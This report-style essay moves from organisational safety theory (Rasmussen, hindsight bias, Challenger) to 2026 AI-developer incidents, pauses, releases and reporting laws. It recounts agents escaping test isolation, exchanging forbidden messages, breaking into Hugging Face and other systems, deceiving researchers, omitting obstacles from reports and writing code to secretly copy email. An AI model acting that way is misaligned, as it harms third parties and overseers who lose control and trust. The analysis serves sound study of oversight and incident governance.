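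The utilities moved in a few years to reactors several times larger than any they had run, rather than drifting toward the boundary, and they had little idea where it was. The air force began with a practice that was dangerous from the start and retreated after each crash. Its leaders were also avoiding a different boundary from the one a company avoids, because they feared losing their bombers rather than losing money.

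Rasmussen's model therefore describes only one route to disaster. It is also very open to interpretation, because investigators usually find the safety boundary only after someone has crossed it. A hospital that drops a safety check and has no accident has also moved towards the boundary, but people may praise it for becoming efficient. The model is more useful if an organisation records how far its practice has moved from the original standard. For the shuttle, the standard was that no hot gas should reach the O-rings. Managers who compared each flight with that standard, instead of with the worst earlier flight, would have seen in 1981 that the design had failed.

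Rasmussen wanted organisations to show workers where the boundary of safe operation lies and let them practise recovering near it. Pilots can do this in a simulator, but reactor operators could not get the same practice for a size of plant that did not yet exist.

### Hindsight and the cases nobody investigates

An investigator who knows the outcome of an event will find it hard to judge what people should have seen beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people accounts of little-known historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and telling some of them the outcome. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

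*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Challenger Commission's verdict as a failure to prevent a "predictable accident." Some of the evidence is strong because it dates from before the launch. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his company in a memo that a booster joint could fail and kill a crew. But hundreds of other parts could also have destroyed the shuttle if they failed, and engineers were worried about some of those too. A senior NASA official told the Commission that the boosters had seemed among the least worrying parts of the programme.

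The link between cold and damage also looks clearer now than it did then, because anyone who knows why Challenger failed will sort the flights by temperature. An analyst who did not know might also have tried humidity, booster age and many other factors. Even if 20 factors had no effect, there would be about a 6 percent chance that at least one would show a pattern that chance produces only 1 time in 300. This objection is fairly weak here, because Thiokol's engineers had named cold as a cause a year earlier and had run bench tests of its effect.

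Selection is a more serious problem, because official inquiries, like lists of disasters, leave out warnings that were not followed by an accident. Suppose managers overrule an engineer's warning in 900 hazardous projects, and ten of those projects end in disaster. Every inquiry will find an overruled warning, yet about 99 percent of the projects with one end safely. If managers had overruled warnings in only 20 projects, including the same ten, half of those projects would have ended in disaster, but the ten inquiries would read the same. Inquiries can show how a warning failed to prevent an accident, but not how dangerous it generally is to overrule one.

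Pressure to hurry is also common. Nearly every large project has a deadline or a rival, so finding one before an accident shows little about its effect. The evidence is stronger for Boeing, because the timing of its decision and the terms it offered Southwest connect the rivalry to particular choices. Documents can establish such a link in one case, but showing how often it occurs requires comparisons across many firms, like those for airlines and garages.

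Sagan partly avoided the problem by choosing a system that had never had the disaster he feared most. Researchers can also study decisions to stop. In January 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 after batteries failed on two aircraft within ten days, although nobody had died. Airlines lost three months of 787 flights while Boeing redesigned the battery and its casing. Boeing and the FAA responded much faster than they did in 2018, and to less harm, perhaps partly because a burnt battery is hard to blame on a pilot. Because nobody knows whether the grounding prevented a crash, researchers have studied it far less than the decision to let the 737 MAX keep flying.

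## AI developers in 2025 and 2026: incidents, pauses and releases

Official inquiries usually follow disasters, but in 2026 the companies that develop the most capable AI systems had a series of failures that fell short of disaster. They told the public about many of them and kept competing for customers throughout. These companies sell models, the trained programs behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Most of the failures involved agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to work through a long task without a person directing each step.

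### The July intrusions

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed a break-in. Five days later OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran the tests on isolated computers, using models with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. The agents got past the isolation, exchanged messages that the tests did not allow, and searched other companies' systems for answers to their tasks. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and later took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Fortune (2026) reported that the incident also affected four other services.

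Several conditions had to coincide for the break-in to happen. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (about 22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI found that agents could become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The company had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but had not applied them to these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The July version might have done less, because the company has since improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

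OpenAI had also had near misses. In late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related failure in July did not know how significant that was. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Security staff closed the weaknesses they had found, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, and OpenAI did not detect the wider problem until 19 July. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organisations examine themselves critically after a near miss, as well as repairing the part that failed, but OpenAI did not carry out that kind of examination until after the break-in.

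Other developers had similar failures. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed faults in the testing environment, while outside experts thought the larger lesson was that organisations need stronger controls. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

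In independent tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Cross. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that in one case an agent tried to trick a person into running harmful code.

Ten in 122 is about 8 percent, so unauthorised actions in tests are common enough for researchers to study with a few hundred runs. Disasters are the rare failure, and their probability also depends on how often an intrusion leads to serious harm. Five cases without a disaster show only that the chance of disaster in each case is probably below about 45 percent.

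### What the companies stopped

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the behaviour that scores well is strengthened. Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments.

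OpenAI paused training again in September. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). One agent, for instance, had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives another cause for the pause: a configuration error that month had given a research model limited internet access.

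| Measure | How long it lasted | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs, other research and work on products |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | That run | The same |
| Anthropic's restrictions | Several weeks | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Other development |
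| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days, until 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Sales, including the launch of two smaller models |

OpenAI said that the summer pause "did not halt all research." The company used the time to isolate its test computers more strictly and to extend its monitoring, which takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI reported great cost and delay, but gave no figure that would let outsiders judge how much progress it had given up.

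Before ending the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, so two months of repairs had left gaps. This time, however, OpenAI was deliberately looking for gaps, and it says it fixed them before training resumed. On 22 October, the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times.

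### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ranks its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. At that level, the April 2025 version of the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

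On 7 August OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, might be at this level, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra was. Two days later it announced the release in its *Safety overview* (2026), calling GPT-6 Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The announcement came 44 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra had taken no part in the July intrusions and that OpenAI had added monitoring and isolation since then. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that when people tried to get forbidden help with hacking in a test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, refused 59 percent. However, OpenAI wrote the rules, ran this test and decided that the safeguards were good enough. A company with less to gain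 from the release might have made the same decision, but outsiders had little means of checking the decision.

### Shelving one model and releasing the next

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. The company had expected it to work without human help much better than GPT-6 Astra did, so cancelling it meant giving up a product it could have sold.

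Customers would also have noticed this fault. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users. A business that lets an agent handle its accounts would want it to do both well. As with reactor shutdowns, competition can encourage a firm to fix a fault that quickly costs it money. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will hold back an unreliable product, but weaker evidence that it would hold back a reliable one with a small chance of causing a disaster.

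OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, in late October, and said it was more likely than its predecessor to stay within its task and admit problems. GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter version, Sol, followed on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI reported that both models more often left out obstacles when describing their work, and that in early tests they resisted attempts to bypass their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI adjusted the refusal limits and said it was still investigating the omissions.

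The model's poor reporting of its own work was also part of the reason OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have reduced the fault to a tolerable level, or it may have accepted more of it the second time. The published descriptions do not show which, because they give no common measure of the fault for the two models.

By then OpenAI had released at least four models at the Critical level in eleven weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra was also its first public model rated High for self-improvement, meaning the ability to help develop better AI. OpenAI had built a central system to monitor and stop its models' work before expanding their internal use. Each release's safeguards may have justified it, but a rating that once caused alarm can come to seem routine, as O-ring erosion did at NASA.

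The day after the November launch, OpenAI disclosed another near miss. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to someone who had no right to see it, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that training meant to help models resist malicious instructions had caused this behavior.

### Promises to slow down

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. It would no longer commit to pausing if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is the clearest sign of competitive pressure in the case, because it made the commitment to pause depend on how far ahead the company was. Anthropic still stopped some of its tests and training within six months, despite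 the weaker promise.

Other statements were conditional too. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would also prefer a slower pace but that rivals made this difficult. Someone may make such a statement because they want to slow down and cannot do it alone, or because they expect never to have to keep the promise. Their efforts to bring the condition about are better evidence of what they want.

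On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Evaluators would also let competitors verify a pause, which some formal models of pacing require. Neither company accepted a limit on its own speed, which would have been a bigger step.

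*Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that Hassabis and Elon Musk also supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. It also cites critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Some rules would do so, since rich companies can more easily afford monitoring that uses a fifth more computing power, and requiring a licence to develop large models would keep newcomers out. But a limit that bound only the most advanced developers would help newcomers catch up. The objection is therefore a reason to look closely at who must obey a rule, but it does not show that the danger is small.

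Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Separate decisions like this might be enough if every company judged the risk well and would itself bear all the harm from a disaster, but much of that harm would fall on other people.

President Trump objected on different grounds. Condon quotes him as saying that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. This reasoning holds only if a lead is worth more than the safety a country gives up to keep it. Jackson (2026) disputes this in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that a country or firm that adopts advanced AI later but suffers fewer damaging incidents could gain more in the long run. He accepts that small incidents may be a useful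 part of learning, as long as the damage does not outweigh the benefits. His argument applies best to accidents that people can survive and recover from.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as a commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. It could still reduce risk if auditors found faults that a company had missed or ignored.

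Gan doubts that making companies do more safety work will slow the race, because each company still gains as much by arriving early. In his illustrative scenario, making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, instead of a twentieth, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent if they continue to race. If they also coordinate their speed, the chance falls to about 4 percent. Audits in that scenario could make companies devote more computing power to safety but could not replace an agreement on pace.

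### How much the rivalry explains

OpenAI paused training twice, for 25 days in all, without waiting for a rival to join either pause. A company can therefore pause training briefly on its own, even in a market that Bloomberg describes as a heated battle. Nobody knows whether it could do so for a year. Most of OpenAI's product work also continued, so the pauses tested its willingness to delay training more than its willingness to lose customers.

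Competition was not the only influence on these decisions. The agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems, so it would have had reason to pause even without rivals or public pressure. Bloomberg notes that GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, but the timing may have been a coincidence. To measure the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare these companies with a developer of similar models that had no competitors, and no such developer exists.

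It is too early to say whether the pauses made AI development safer. The main events took place within about six months, and most of the details come from the companies. Reported incidents increased after July partly because companies were searching for them. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

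Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their most advanced unreleased models could ever be safe to release. Axios relied on unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot tell how many employees share this view or what evidence they have seen.

### What the law makes companies report

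*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) recommended a system for reporting harm from AI after its release, since even a perfectly designed safety policy cannot prevent every bad outcome. Later that year California passed SB 53, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares with other reporting laws.

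SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or their theft or alteration, if this causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
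- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition. The European Union's AI Act allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. These deadlines apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and the EU has postponed its main requirements for those systems until December 2027 or later. The Act separately requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

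Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's definition leaves out near misses. California's includes some deception that has not yet harmed anybody, but most of its categories require actual harm. The Hugging Face break-in did not kill or injure anyone, so it probably fell outside the categories that require harm, although a regulator might argue that the agents had used deception against OpenAI's controls. The late-May warning was even less likely to qualify, though it was OpenAI's chance to learn with the least damage.

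Aviation routinely collects such warnings. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI, and no agreement on whether repeated failures of one model count as one incident or many. Public databases depend largely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Automated monitors help, but in one study of cloud services that run generative AI, people reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. A good system therefore also needs reports from staff and users.

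AI companies also lack the protection from punishment that encourages pilots to report their mistakes. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that California and about a dozen other states are suing OpenAI, and California's complaint of 17 November refers to the Hugging Face break-in. People harmed by a company's negligence should be able to seek compensation, but lawsuits give companies a reason to say less about the next failure. AI regulators could reduce this conflict by protecting reports of near misses but not of accidents, much as aviation regulators do.

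Public disclosure has already helped other industries learn. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several American banks set up teams to study the July intrusions, although no bank had suffered one. The banks then restricted which systems their own agents could use and how long the agents could run, and planned how to keep operating if they had to shut an agent down.
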